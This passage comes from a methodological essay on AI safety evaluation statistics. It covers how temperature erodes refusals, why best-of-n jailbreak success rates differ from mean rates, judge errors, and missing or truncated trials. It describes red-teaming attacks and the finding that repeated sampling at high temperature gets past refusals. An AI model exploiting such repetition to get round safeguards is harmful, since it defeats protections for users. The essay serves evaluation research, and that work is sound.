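The example's numbers are invented, but they follow from the temperature formula. Suppose the response depends on a choice between two opening tokens, one leading to a refusal and one to a harmful answer. If the refusal's score is higher by d, the formula reduces to

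P(harmful answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(d / T))

The probability moves towards 50% as the temperature rises but never passes it, whichever token leads. The formula gives the results in the ten-prompt example, at temperatures 0.2 and 1, if the harmful opening leads by about 1.4 on two prompts and the refusal leads by about 2.9 on the other eight.

The effect of temperature on a prompt's compliance rate depends on how far the logit for refusing exceeds the logit for complying. If the gap is 0.5, the model complies in 8% of trials at temperature 0.2 and 38% at temperature 1. If the gap is 6, it complies in only 0.25% of trials even at temperature 1.

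The insider-trading results fit the formula fairly well. DeepSeek and Qwen3 started near 0% and rose towards 50%, Mistral started high and drifted down towards it, and the three models at 0% may have had a very large lead for the safe choice. With only one prompt, there were no opposite shifts on other prompts to cancel the effect, so all of it appeared in the average. The formula doesn't explain why DeepSeek's rate fell again above a temperature of 0.6, which is unsurprising because the model draws many tokens before it acts and any of them could change what it does.

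The assumption of one early choice is realistic for refusals. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of Qwen 2.5's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts began with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of samples on refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those began with a different refusal phrase, and the rest began with no known refusal phrase.

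The second part of the Broadwater study also provides evidence that failures at temperature zero are as concentrated as in the example. Four models each answered about 225 prompts three times at that temperature. In 81.7% of the model-prompt pairs, none of the three responses failed, yet the overall failure rate was 14.4%. About 79% of the responses in the remaining pairs must therefore have failed.

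In a parallel case, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models for social bias and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Responses the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Quantization and temperature affect a model differently, but both should matter most when the model gives the options nearly equal probability.

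### How many refusals survive at high temperature

Howard and colleagues ran the most direct test of how raising temperature affects refusals. They gave 2,650 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, to seven open models and first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. They then drew ten samples per prompt at temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and three judge models voted on each response.

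Of the prompts that models refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% were also refused in any one sample at temperature 2.0. But over ten samples, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal in each sample, about 57% would have lost it at least once. Part of the gap arises because the 8.1% includes incoherent responses. The rest suggests that some prompts are much more likely than others to lose their refusal.

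The effect at ordinary temperatures was much smaller. These are the shares of greedy refusals that survived for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompt set | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 98.6% | 92.0% |
| XSTest | 99.1% | 97.6% | 92.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 98.5% | 97.5% | 92.1% |

Most of the loss came at temperatures above 1.5, which few products use. The measure also counts only refusals that disappear, not harmful answers that turn into refusals, so it can't show whether the average rate of harm went up. A lost refusal isn't always harmful either, because some of the refused prompts were harmless questions that the model should have answered.

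### When the average should move too

Changes in individual prompts' results can cancel out only if there are prompts on both sides of the tie. A test with one scenario has no other prompts to offset a change, and having a handful of similar scenarios helps little. Agent evaluations often have so few scenarios because each takes a long time to build. In these evaluations, temperature is likely to affect the headline number whenever the model is close to a tie.

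In ordinary refusal tests, a well-trained model refuses most harmful prompts. Suppose it refuses 90 out of 100 under greedy decoding, and each refusal has a 1.5% chance of failing at temperature 1, which is about the loss for Llama on WildJailbreak. That raises the mean rate of answering harmful prompts by 1.35 points. To offset this, the model would have to refuse each of the other ten prompts 13.5% of the time. A small increase is therefore expected, as in Broadwater's figures for Gemma. Larsen's result for compliance is an unexplained exception.

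Tasks with many steps could show larger effects. If an agent never takes an unsafe action under greedy decoding but has a 1% chance of taking one at each step with sampling, 33% of 40-step runs will contain at least one unsafe action. Randomness can also reduce harm. If a harmful plan succeeds only when the agent gets all 40 steps right, a 1% chance of a mistake at each step cuts the success rate from 100% to 67%.

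This is still conjecture. The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that the agent never notices or repairs a mistake, but real agents sometimes do both. The insider-trading task doesn't test the conjecture, because everything before the final decision is scripted. None of the experiments described here varies temperature across long runs in which the model chooses every step.

Extreme settings could also change the average by making the text incoherent. The temperature at which this happens depends on the other settings. In a pilot test by Howard and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B with its standard top-p of 0.9 produced degenerate text in 70.5% of responses at temperature 1.5 and in almost all of them at 2.0. They switched to a different rule for removing unlikely tokens, which kept the text readable, and used it for the refusal figures in the table above. A claim about "Llama at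 temperature 2" could therefore describe either a model that produces gibberish or one that still refuses most of what it refused at lower temperatures.

The judge then determines whether gibberish counts as safe. A judge that checks for a list of refusal phrases would count it as compliance, while one that looks for useful instructions would count it as harmless. Howard and colleagues count it as neither a surviving refusal nor a coherent answer. The measured rate at the same temperature could be higher or lower depending on which rule a team adopts.

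### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the models in these experiments are small, old or both. Larsen's four have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024. The seven models in the Howard study include recent ones from the Qwen and Gemma families, but the largest has 27 billion parameters, and the researchers switched reasoning off in every model that supported it. Libert and colleagues tested much larger models, but only on the one scenario, and several of those models did not fail at any temperature.

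These results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. Stronger safety training might make refusals even more likely relative to harmful answers, so temperature would matter less. Long reasoning adds thousands of random draws before the answer, which might make temperature matter more, although the model might still reach the same conclusion through different reasoning. Outside researchers can't test the effect of temperature on the newest Claude models, which accept only a temperature of 1.

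These experiments also don't show how the best-of-n rate changes with temperature when n is large. Larsen's study ran at most 20 trials per prompt, which would produce no failures on more than a third of prompts with a 5% chance of failure per trial. Those prompts account for the example's rise from 20% to 94%. A direct test could run 300 prompts 100 times each at temperatures 0.3 and 1.0. That would take 60,000 responses, fewer than Larsen collected.

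## Why an average and a best-of-n figure cannot be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, although on models from 2023. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at 51 decoding settings to check a published claim that one attack was almost three times as effective as another.

### 89% against 31%

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues tested their own method, Generation Exploitation, and a well-known rival, GCG, on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their method succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%, so they concluded that theirs was more effective.

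The results for the two methods were counted differently. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request, and the judge evaluated one response generated from the final result under fixed settings. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 decoding configurations, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge evaluated only that one.

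Chouldechova and colleagues write out what each percentage estimates. In slightly simplified notation, the two estimands are:

α(GCG) = P[J(R) = 1]

α(GE) = P[J(R_φ,k) = 1 for at least one φ and k]

J(R) = 1 means that the judge counts response R as harmful, φ is one of the 49 configurations, and k runs from 1 to 8. (The second line treats the judge as having checked all 392 responses. Letting the scoring model choose one lowered the rate only modestly when Chouldechova and colleagues tried both.) The GCG figure is a mean rate, and the other is a best-of-392 rate. If responses are independent and p_i(φ) is the chance that one response to request i is harmful under configuration φ, the second estimand becomes

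α(GE) = E[1 − Π (1 − p_i(φ))^8]

where the product runs over the configurations and E is the average over requests. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful response under every configuration would count as a success 98% of the time.

Converting one figure into the other requires the per-prompt probabilities. A best-of-392 rate of 89% could come from a mean rate as low as about 0.6%, if every request had the same chance of producing a harmful response, or as high as 89%, if each request either always or never produced one. GCG's mean rate of 31% is consistent with a best-of-392 rate anywhere from 31% to almost 100%. The published figures therefore don't show which method is better on either measure. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

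Comparing the methods at equal compute would still allow GCG more than one response, because extra responses take very little compute once GCG has run. Compute is still a possible defence of comparing 392 responses with one, since attackers care about it. By the estimate in an earlier section, GCG takes 256,000 passes through the model for each request, while 392 responses of 500 tokens take about 196,000, so the comparison is less lopsided in compute than it looks. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging responses to 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produces along the way, which would give both methods the same number of chances.

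### How much of the 89% came from repetition

Huang and colleagues had attributed their method's effectiveness to the choice of decoding settings. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat with the same 100 requests. They drew 49 responses per request in each of the original 49 configurations, or 240,100 responses per model, and then added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. This let them calculate both a single-response rate and a best-of-49 rate for each configuration.

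For the 13B model, the single-response rate stayed near 20% except in a few configurations at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature, top-k and top-p rose. The two rates behaved differently because the per-prompt probabilities changed as in the ten-prompt example in the last section. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to produce a harmful response, but others went from almost no chance of producing one to a small chance, and 49 attempts were often enough for a harmful response to appear.

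The settings mattered mainly in combination with repeated sampling. Someone who asks once gains little from changing them, at least on this model. The 7B model's single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature, so a flat rate isn't a general rule even within one model family.

The replication also hints at what a fair comparison might have shown. A single response to a plain request succeeded about 20% of the time, less than the 31% that Huang and colleagues reported for a single response after GCG. The two numbers come from different experiments, so the evidence is weak, but it favors GCG, whereas the comparison of 89% with 31% made GCG look worse.

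### Asking again as a baseline

If repetition alone can produce high success rates, an attack with many attempts should have to beat a plain request with the same number. Studies often don't check this. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large study by Chu and colleagues that compared 17 attacks on eight models. Each attack had about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline, the unaltered request, had one.

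On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison, the baseline was 31% and the best attack, LAA, reached 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Against that figure, LAA's lead shrinks from 57 points to 5. Most of the other attacks had scored below 60%.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing their 83% directly with Chu and colleagues' figure because the two teams used different judges, though they expect the judges to agree on most responses. Their paper also gives the model's size as 7B in the main text but 13B in the appendix. Temperature 2.0 can make a model write gibberish, as the last section described, and the judge came from Huang and colleagues, who found that it marked some empty outputs as harmful and had to filter them out. Some of the 83% may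 therefore be nonsense that the judge wrongly marked as harmful.

Many of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One is for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules. Including such requests inflates the scores of both the baseline and the attacks, so even a perfectly matched comparison on this set would be weak evidence about safety.

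Nguyen and colleagues provide a second test of plain repetition, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Asked once, Llama 2 7B answered none of their 50 harmful requests, according to all three judges. With the 100 repeats described in the first section, the share answered rose to 100% under the list of refusal phrases and 50% under the stricter language-model judge. Under that judge, the best of eight named attacks on Llama 2 7B had reached 30%, and those attacks were allowed 1 to 25 responses. A paper that put the 100 repeats in the same table as those attacks could have presented repetition as the strongest attack.

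### A ranking that reversed

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna, and the better attack became the worse one:

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original test: responses allowed | 1 | up to 25, in five separate searches |
| Original test: success rate | 32% | 64% |
| Revised test: responses allowed | 5 | up to 5, in one search |
| Revised test: success rate | 66% | 16% |

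Rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version once and report no significance tests, but with 50 requests both gaps are more than three standard errors wide, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause is harder to identify because, for rewriting, the revised test changed both the number of responses and the number of separate searches. The figures are consistent with the number of searches having mattered. If one search succeeds on 16% of requests, and every request is equally easy, five independent searches would succeed on 58%, close to the 64% in the original test. This is only a rough check because requests differ in difficulty.

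The revised test isn't an equal comparison either. Rewriting uses extra calls to revise each request and check for refusals, so it needs more calls than DeepInception to produce five responses. The experiment shows that the original ranking depended on the number of attempts allowed, but it doesn't show which attack is better. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success over a range of budgets so that readers can see where the ranking of two attacks reverses.

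### Two meanings of "best"

Even figures reported as the best result can measure different things. A team that tries several versions of an attack can report the success rate of the best version over all requests, or the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues found both figures labelled "Top-1". The second can never be lower than the first, because it includes every request on which the best version succeeds.

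Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, calculated both figures, along with the average over all versions, from the same sets of responses to 100 HarmBench requests:

| Attack, model and number of versions | Average version | Best version | Any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B, 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B, 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
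| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B, 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B, 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B, 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

On Mistral 7B, bijection learning scores higher than PAIR in each of the last two columns. Comparing PAIR's "any version" figure of 88% with bijection learning's "best version" figure of 81% would make PAIR look like the stronger attack. Even within each column, the comparison is uneven, because one attack had 36 chances and the other had nine.

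Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three figures, which requires no extra experiments because anyone who knows the best version must have run the others. This is good advice, but the average, unlike the other two figures, depends on which versions the team decides to include. Most of the 36 versions of bijection learning hardly worked on Mistral 7B, and leaving them out would have made its average several times higher. The nine versions of PAIR also include some with one round of attempts and some with three, and the three-round versions alone average 59% on Mistral 7B.

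The "any version" column also mixes two effects. A new version may succeed because it differs from the others or because it is another try. A team could separate these effects by running the best version nine or 36 times and counting how many requests get an answer at least once.

### How a judge's mistakes accumulate

We have assumed so far that the judge is right, but its mistakes affect an average and a best-of-n rate very differently.

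Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful. A model that never produces a harmful response will then have a measured mean rate of about 1%. But the repeated-attempt formula applies to the judge's mistakes as well as to real failures, so the same model's best-of-100 rate will be about 63%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless responses.

Let the same judge also miss one harmful response in ten. The results for four kinds of prompt are then:

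| True chance of harm per response | True best-of-100 rate | Reported mean rate | Reported best-of-100 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% | 67% |
| 1% | 63% | 1.9% | 85% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 9.9% | over 99.9% |

The distortion is greatest for the safest prompts. But missed harmful responses hardly affect the best-of-100 rate when prompts fail often. A judge that misses half of all harmful responses would halve the mean rate, but for a prompt that fails 10% of the time, it would still flag at least one harmful response in 99% of sets of 100. A judge can therefore be accurate enough for one measure but not for the other.

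These calculations treat each mistake as independent. If a judge misreads a particular refusal and the model repeats that refusal word for word, the mistakes cluster on a few prompts and spread more slowly across the whole set. If the judge misses every answer of a certain kind, it will still miss them with more attempts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks real judges against people. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, kept responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and obtained human labels for 6,642 of them. People agreed that 1,437 were harmful, which is about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

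The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. With that many, even a judge that made one mistake in 10,000 would raise a false alarm on 63% of requests that never produced a harmful response. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks shown, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

The correction multiplies the reported rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people confirmed. This is accurate if each success rests on one positive verdict, but it lowers the rate too much when a request has twenty, because at least one of them is more likely to be correct. The paper therefore advises collecting several positive verdicts for each request instead of stopping at the first. This helps only if someone then reads the responses, because even a request that never produces harm will get twenty positive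 verdicts if the team samples long enough.

The paper's title refers to another result, that four other judges were on average only slightly better than chance at separating harmful from harmless responses. This result sounds worse than it is because the test included only responses that one judge had already marked as harmful, rightly or wrongly, which removed most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed. However, the sample is about right for studying the responses that decide a best-of-n rate, since those are exactly the ones that some judge has marked as harmful.

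Earlier research on problem-solving found the same pattern. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied models that retry a programming task until their code passes a set of tests, although code with hidden bugs sometimes passes too. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be false. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when computing was treated as free. Similarly, in a safety test, a request that first "succeeds" at the ninetieth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that succeeds at the second.

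### When another model chooses what the judge sees

Huang and colleagues used a scoring model to choose which one of the 392 responses their judge would see. This selection introduces its own bias. The scoring model can pass over a harmful response, which makes the rate too low. If it makes the same mistakes as the judge, it will tend to choose the harmless response that the judge is most likely to label harmful, which makes the rate too high.

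The size of the overestimate depends on how similar the scoring model is to the judge. Suppose the scoring model picks one response from 392 harmless ones, and the judge mistakenly calls 1% of harmless responses harmful. If the scoring model's choices are unrelated to the judge's mistakes, the judge will be wrong about 1% of the chosen responses. If the two models score every response identically, the judge will be wrong about the chosen response whenever it misjudges any of the 392, which happens 98% of the time. Huang and colleagues trained the scoring model in the same way as the judge, on different examples of the same kind, so their test falls somewhere between these extremes. Nobody can tell where without reading the chosen responses.

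The same problem makes it harder to compare judges. When an attack produced several responses per request, Nguyen and colleagues counted any response for the phrase list, used a scoring model to choose one response for the trained classifier, and took the highest score from the language model. The judges may therefore have judged different responses, and part of the gap between their rates could come from how the responses were selected.

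In two of the attacks, PAP and PAIR, the model that served as final judge had also helped to write or improve the requests. PAP succeeded on 100% of requests to Vicuna according to that model and on 18% according to the trained classifier. Shared weaknesses could explain some of this difference, but so could different standards, because the classifier also gave DeepInception no successes. Using a judge that took no part in the attack would have ruled out shared weaknesses. A judge's accuracy also has to be checked on the whole procedure, including the choice of response, and not just on single responses.

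### When two rates can be compared

Two rates are comparable when they are measured with the same prompts, number of attempts, decoding settings, stopping rule and judge.

Most comparisons between success rates are invalid if the numbers of attempts differ, but there is one exception. A best-of-n rate can't fall as n grows, so if a model does worse with fewer attempts against it, it would also do worse with equal numbers. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a Gray Swan test of prompt injections in which a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5. Anthropic tested Opus 5 without extra safeguards and GPT-5.6 Sol through a public service that may have had some, which strengthens the conclusion that Opus 5 was more resistant. The same reasoning doesn't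 apply to the 89% and 31% from 2023, because the method with the higher rate also had more attempts.

Two best-of-n figures with the same n still cannot be compared if the prompts differ. The same card gives a success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra gives 27.0% for the same model and number of attempts. Gray Swan supplied the attacks for both, but the two sets were different. VentureBeat compared how four laboratories had reported on prompt injection in spring 2026 and found that their measures had even less in common. Anthropic's 31.5% was the share of attempts that hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser when attackers adapted to the model. OpenAI's 0.963 was a score for resisting known attacks through a different route, so subtracting it from 1 gives a figure, 3.7%, that is not comparable with 31.5%.

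Decoding settings have to match because they change how quickly a rate grows with n. On Llama 2 13B, two configurations with the same single-response rate could have very different best-of-49 rates.

The stopping rule matters most when a team rescores old responses with a new judge. Suppose the team originally stopped sampling at the first response that contained no phrase from a list of refusals, and that response was gibberish. A stricter judge would find no harmful response for that prompt, although the next attempt might have produced one. The new rate would be lower than if the team had used the stricter judge to decide when to stop sampling.

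Using the same judge is necessary in most cases, but it doesn't guarantee a fair result. For single responses, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected rate is

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly marks. Take two models that both give harmful answers half the time. If the judge catches 76% and wrongly marks 16% for one model, the reported rate is 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly marks 30% for the other, the reported rate is 60%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, so its overall accuracy would give no warning.

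Real judges do treat models differently. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) noticed that their judges often mistook one kind of refusal by Claude 2.1 for compliance, which rarely happened with other models. In the same paper, changing the judge reversed a ranking. With a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report a judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack.

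If a team keeps every response and verdict, in order, for each prompt, anyone can later calculate either the average or the best-of-n rate, or rescore the responses with a new judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because others had not kept detailed enough data.

Publishing both rates is the next best thing, and Anthropic does so for attacks by an automated tool that makes 200 attempts on each scenario. The two rates don't always agree:

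| Model and test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, operating a computer, with reasoning | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, operating a computer, without reasoning | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |
| Mythos 5, coding, without added safeguards | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, coding, with added safeguards | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

In both pairs, the configuration with fewer successful attempts has more scenarios in which an attack got through. The differences are small (0.45% and 0.41% of 8,000 attempts are about 36 and 33 successes) and could be chance. Someone who saw only 0.45% for one configuration and 11 of 40 for the other could not tell which was safer. Reporting both figures for each configuration at least makes it clear that the data don't settle which is safer.

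### When no rate is needed

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to work that produces numbers for comparison. Much red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, has other aims, such as learning whether a model can be made to reveal private data or discovering kinds of failure nobody had thought of. One verified example is enough for these aims, however many attempts it took. The developer can start repairing the weakness without knowing its rate, and needs comparable rates only to show that the repair made the model safer.

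## Failed, empty and truncated responses

The rates discussed so far apply when nearly every trial produces a response that a judge can read. Some trials instead produce a truncated response, an error message or nothing, and the team has to decide how to count them. If a quarter of the trials fail, that decision can double the reported rate.

### Why trials fail

Some kinds of failure are much more likely than others to be connected with the behaviour under study:

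| What goes wrong | Likely to be related to the behaviour? |
|---|---|
| The response reaches the token limit | Yes. A refusal may take two sentences and a harmful answer several pages, so the limit cuts off more harmful answers |
| Reasoning uses up the tokens before the answer starts | Often. A model may reason for longer about requests that it is close to refusing |
| The completion is empty | It depends on the cause, which the software may not report |
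| The provider's filter blocks the request or response | Almost always, because the filter looks for harmful content |
| The answer is in the wrong format | Often. A model told to answer "A" or "B" may write a refusal instead |
| A tool or the test environment crashes | Usually not, although an agent that deletes files can cause the crash itself |
| The run times out | Sometimes. Long runs time out more often and give an agent more chances to misbehave |
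| The text is incoherent | Often, because high temperatures and fine-tuning can change both coherence and behaviour |

If failures are unrelated to the behaviour being measured, dropping them reduces precision but doesn't bias the result. But if unsafe responses fail more often than safe ones, the remaining trials are a biased sample, and running more trials in the same way doesn't remove the bias.

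A token limit can truncate responses to some kinds of prompt much more often than others. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) tested a model with a limit of 200 tokens. About 70% of the model's responses to harmless prompts reached the limit, compared with 18% of its responses to toxic ones. The model refused about 85% of the toxic prompts, and short refusals probably explain most of the difference.

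The paper kept the truncated responses, which is reasonable for counting refusals because a refusal usually shows in the first sentence. If it had dropped them, the refusal rate on toxic prompts could have been anywhere from 82% to 100%, depending on how many of them were refusals. The paper warns that the other answers may not be complete or helpful.

How to count a filtered response depends on what the team is testing. If it is testing a product, a blocked response is a safe outcome, because the user never sees the harmful text. The trial counts as missing if the team is testing the underlying model, because the filter has hidden the result.

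### Dropping, counting or retrying

Suppose a team runs one trial on each of 200 prompts and gets 120 safe responses, 30 unsafe responses and 50 unfinished ones. The unsafe rate depends on what it does with the 50:

| Treatment of the 50 unfinished trials | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 30 out of 150 | 20% |
| Count them as safe | 30 out of 200 | 15% |
| Count them as unsafe | 80 out of 200 | 40% |

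The last two figures are bounds. The unsafe rate for these 200 trials would have been between 15% and 40% no matter how the 50 responses had ended.

Dropping the 50 unfinished trials amounts to assuming that 10 of them would have been unsafe, the same rate as among the finished trials. If the token limit mostly cut off long, compliant answers, 40 of them might have been unsafe, which would have made the overall rate 35%.

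The distance between the bounds equals the share of unfinished trials, here 25 percentage points. The standard error of the 20% figure is only about 3.3 points. Ten times as many prompts would reduce the standard error to about 1 point, but the bounds would stay 25 points apart if a quarter of the trials still failed.

Missing trials can make a best-of-n rate even more uncertain, because one unfinished trial is enough to leave a prompt undecided. Suppose the 200 trials were ten each on 20 prompts, the 30 unsafe responses came from six of the prompts, and each of the other 14 had at least one unfinished trial. The best-of-10 rate could be anything from 30% to 100%.

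Many teams simply run a failed trial again until it works. This gives the same answer as dropping the failures. In the example, each attempt has a 15% chance of an unsafe response and a 25% chance of failing, so the chance that a trial eventually ends in an unsafe response is

0.15 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.25² × 0.15 + … = 0.15 / (1 − 0.25) = 20%

Stopping after three attempts and dropping whatever is still unfinished also gives 20%. When prompts differ, retrying gives the same rate as dropping the failures and then averaging the rates for each prompt, because retrying leaves every prompt with the same number of results. The main difference is that dropping 50 trials leaves visibly fewer results, while retrying leaves 200 complete responses and no sign of the failures unless the team logs every attempt.

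Retrying is fine when the cause is clearly technical, such as a lost connection. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of whether models keep refusing when users say they plan to treat themselves, has a good set of rules. The researchers listed in advance which technical failures allowed a retry, retried with the same inputs and settings, and never regenerated a response because of its content. They kept truncated responses in the main analysis, then repeated it without them to see whether the headline figures or the ranking of the models changed.

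When a token limit cuts off a response, continuing it is better than retrying. A team that runs an open model can feed the unfinished text back in and let the model carry on. This samples from the same distribution as a run with a higher limit, whereas retrying under the old limit favours short responses.

The results should give a count of the remaining failures for each cause, and both bounds beside the team's best estimate. The bounds often settle a comparison. If one model's unsafe rate on a set of trials is between 5% and 8% and another's is between 15% and 40%, the missing trials can't change which model has the higher rate.

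*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a narrower check, which multiplies the share of truncated trials by the difference in pass rate between truncated and complete trials. The product equals the change in the pass rate from dropping the truncated trials. The paper presents it as an upper bound on the effect of truncation, but that holds only if the judge's verdicts on truncated text are roughly right. If 10% of trials are truncated and both groups pass 80% of the time, the product is zero. But if every truncated response that passed would have failed when complete, the pass rate is 8 points too high.

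The check found a problem in one combination of model and test category, where the product was 0.10, or 10 points. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had got stuck producing accent marks in response to adversarial prompts. A higher token limit would only have produced more of them, so it is worth reading some truncated responses before raising the limit.

### Failures that nobody notices

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training models, describes how truncation can go unnoticed in results. A team takes a token limit from a test of models that answer directly and uses it on a model that reasons first. The model reaches the limit before it answers, and the scoring code records the missing answer as a zero. The remedy is a few lines of code that count how many responses reached the limit.

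In a safety test, the same mistake can make a model look safer, because scoring code that checks for harmful content may record a trial with no answer as safe.

Limiting a model's reasoning can greatly increase the rate of failed responses. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models choose between options A and B, one of which is always safe. A version of Gemini with a limit on its reasoning failed to give either letter 44.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for Gemini without the limit and less than 5% for every other model. The paper counts these failures as evaluation errors and advises caution about that version's results. Because the missing answers could have been either letter, the lowest and highest possible values of any rate for that version are more than 44 percentage points apart.

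Judges can also return empty responses. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected 350,000 judgements to find out how finely language-model judges can tell chatbots apart. Some of the judges were reasoning models, which use tokens to reason before they give a score. When the token budget was only large enough for the score, they returned empty completions and no error. A judge could therefore drop out of the panel while the description of the study still listed it.

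In one part of the study, longer prompts made a judge return so many empty completions that Anand removed it, along with 12 of the 50 questions. Anand then reran the comparison using only the judges, questions and chatbots that both versions of the test shared. The estimates barely changed, but after the correction no number of questions was enough for a single judge to reach the target reliability, whereas 860 had been enough before. Anand also excluded Qwen3 8B from a second panel because 13.0% of its calls came back empty when it reasoned first.

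An empty verdict is especially dangerous in a safety test that searches the judge's reply for the word "unsafe", because the code doesn't find the word and counts the response as safe.

Stored replies can also be mistaken for new ones. In Anand's study, each judge was supposed to score every item three times, but the gateway that passed requests to the models had stored the first replies and returned them for the repeats. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand discovered this because the logs included an identifier for each response.

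A cached reply is a missing trial, even though it contains a complete response. If a gateway returned cached replies in a best-of-100 test, the team would have one trial per prompt but believe it had 100. Greedy decoding can legitimately produce identical text, but if a long response repeats exactly at temperature 1, the team should check its logs.

### Results from the runs that survive

Raising the temperature makes text less coherent, so the trials that produce usable data at high temperatures may not resemble the ones that fail. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested how well models imitate people in nine experiments on business decisions, at temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0. They allowed up to three attempts at each response and, if none produced usable data, excluded that simulation from the comparison with people.

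The model's answers generally matched the spread of human answers better at higher temperatures. But the share of runs that finished often fell sharply above 1.5, so the result describes only the runs that produced usable answers, as the paper states.

They handled failures differently when a program searched for the best settings, giving each failed setting the worst score seen so far. Ignoring failed runs could have led the search back to unstable settings repeatedly. Counting every unfinished trial as unsafe follows the same logic. This rule is sensible for a developer who wants to avoid risky settings, but it gives only an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves.

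In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used models to predict which of 14 published findings would replicate with human participants. They discarded a study if the model failed to give an allowed answer in 20% of responses. For both Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 reduced the number of usable studies from 13 to 5.

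Both models were most accurate at temperature 1.5, but only five studies were left at that setting, so it's impossible to tell whether the predictions improved or the difficult studies dropped out. The abstract sensibly highlights scores from lower temperatures, where at least ten studies remained.

Some responses were lost because models refused to answer questions on sensitive topics, such as homosexuality in one study, rather than because they produced random text. Those refusals might be what a safety test is meant to measure, and a rule that discards unusable answers would delete them.

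### Filtering out incoherent answers

Research on emergent misalignment usually filters out incoherent answers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes their scoring rule, which later papers have copied with small changes. A judge model scores each answer's alignment and coherence separately, from 0 to 100. The answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50.

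*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that gibberish and refusals can get low alignment scores without being harmful. The coherence rule is meant to keep them from being counted as misaligned, but papers differ on whether the total number of responses still includes them.

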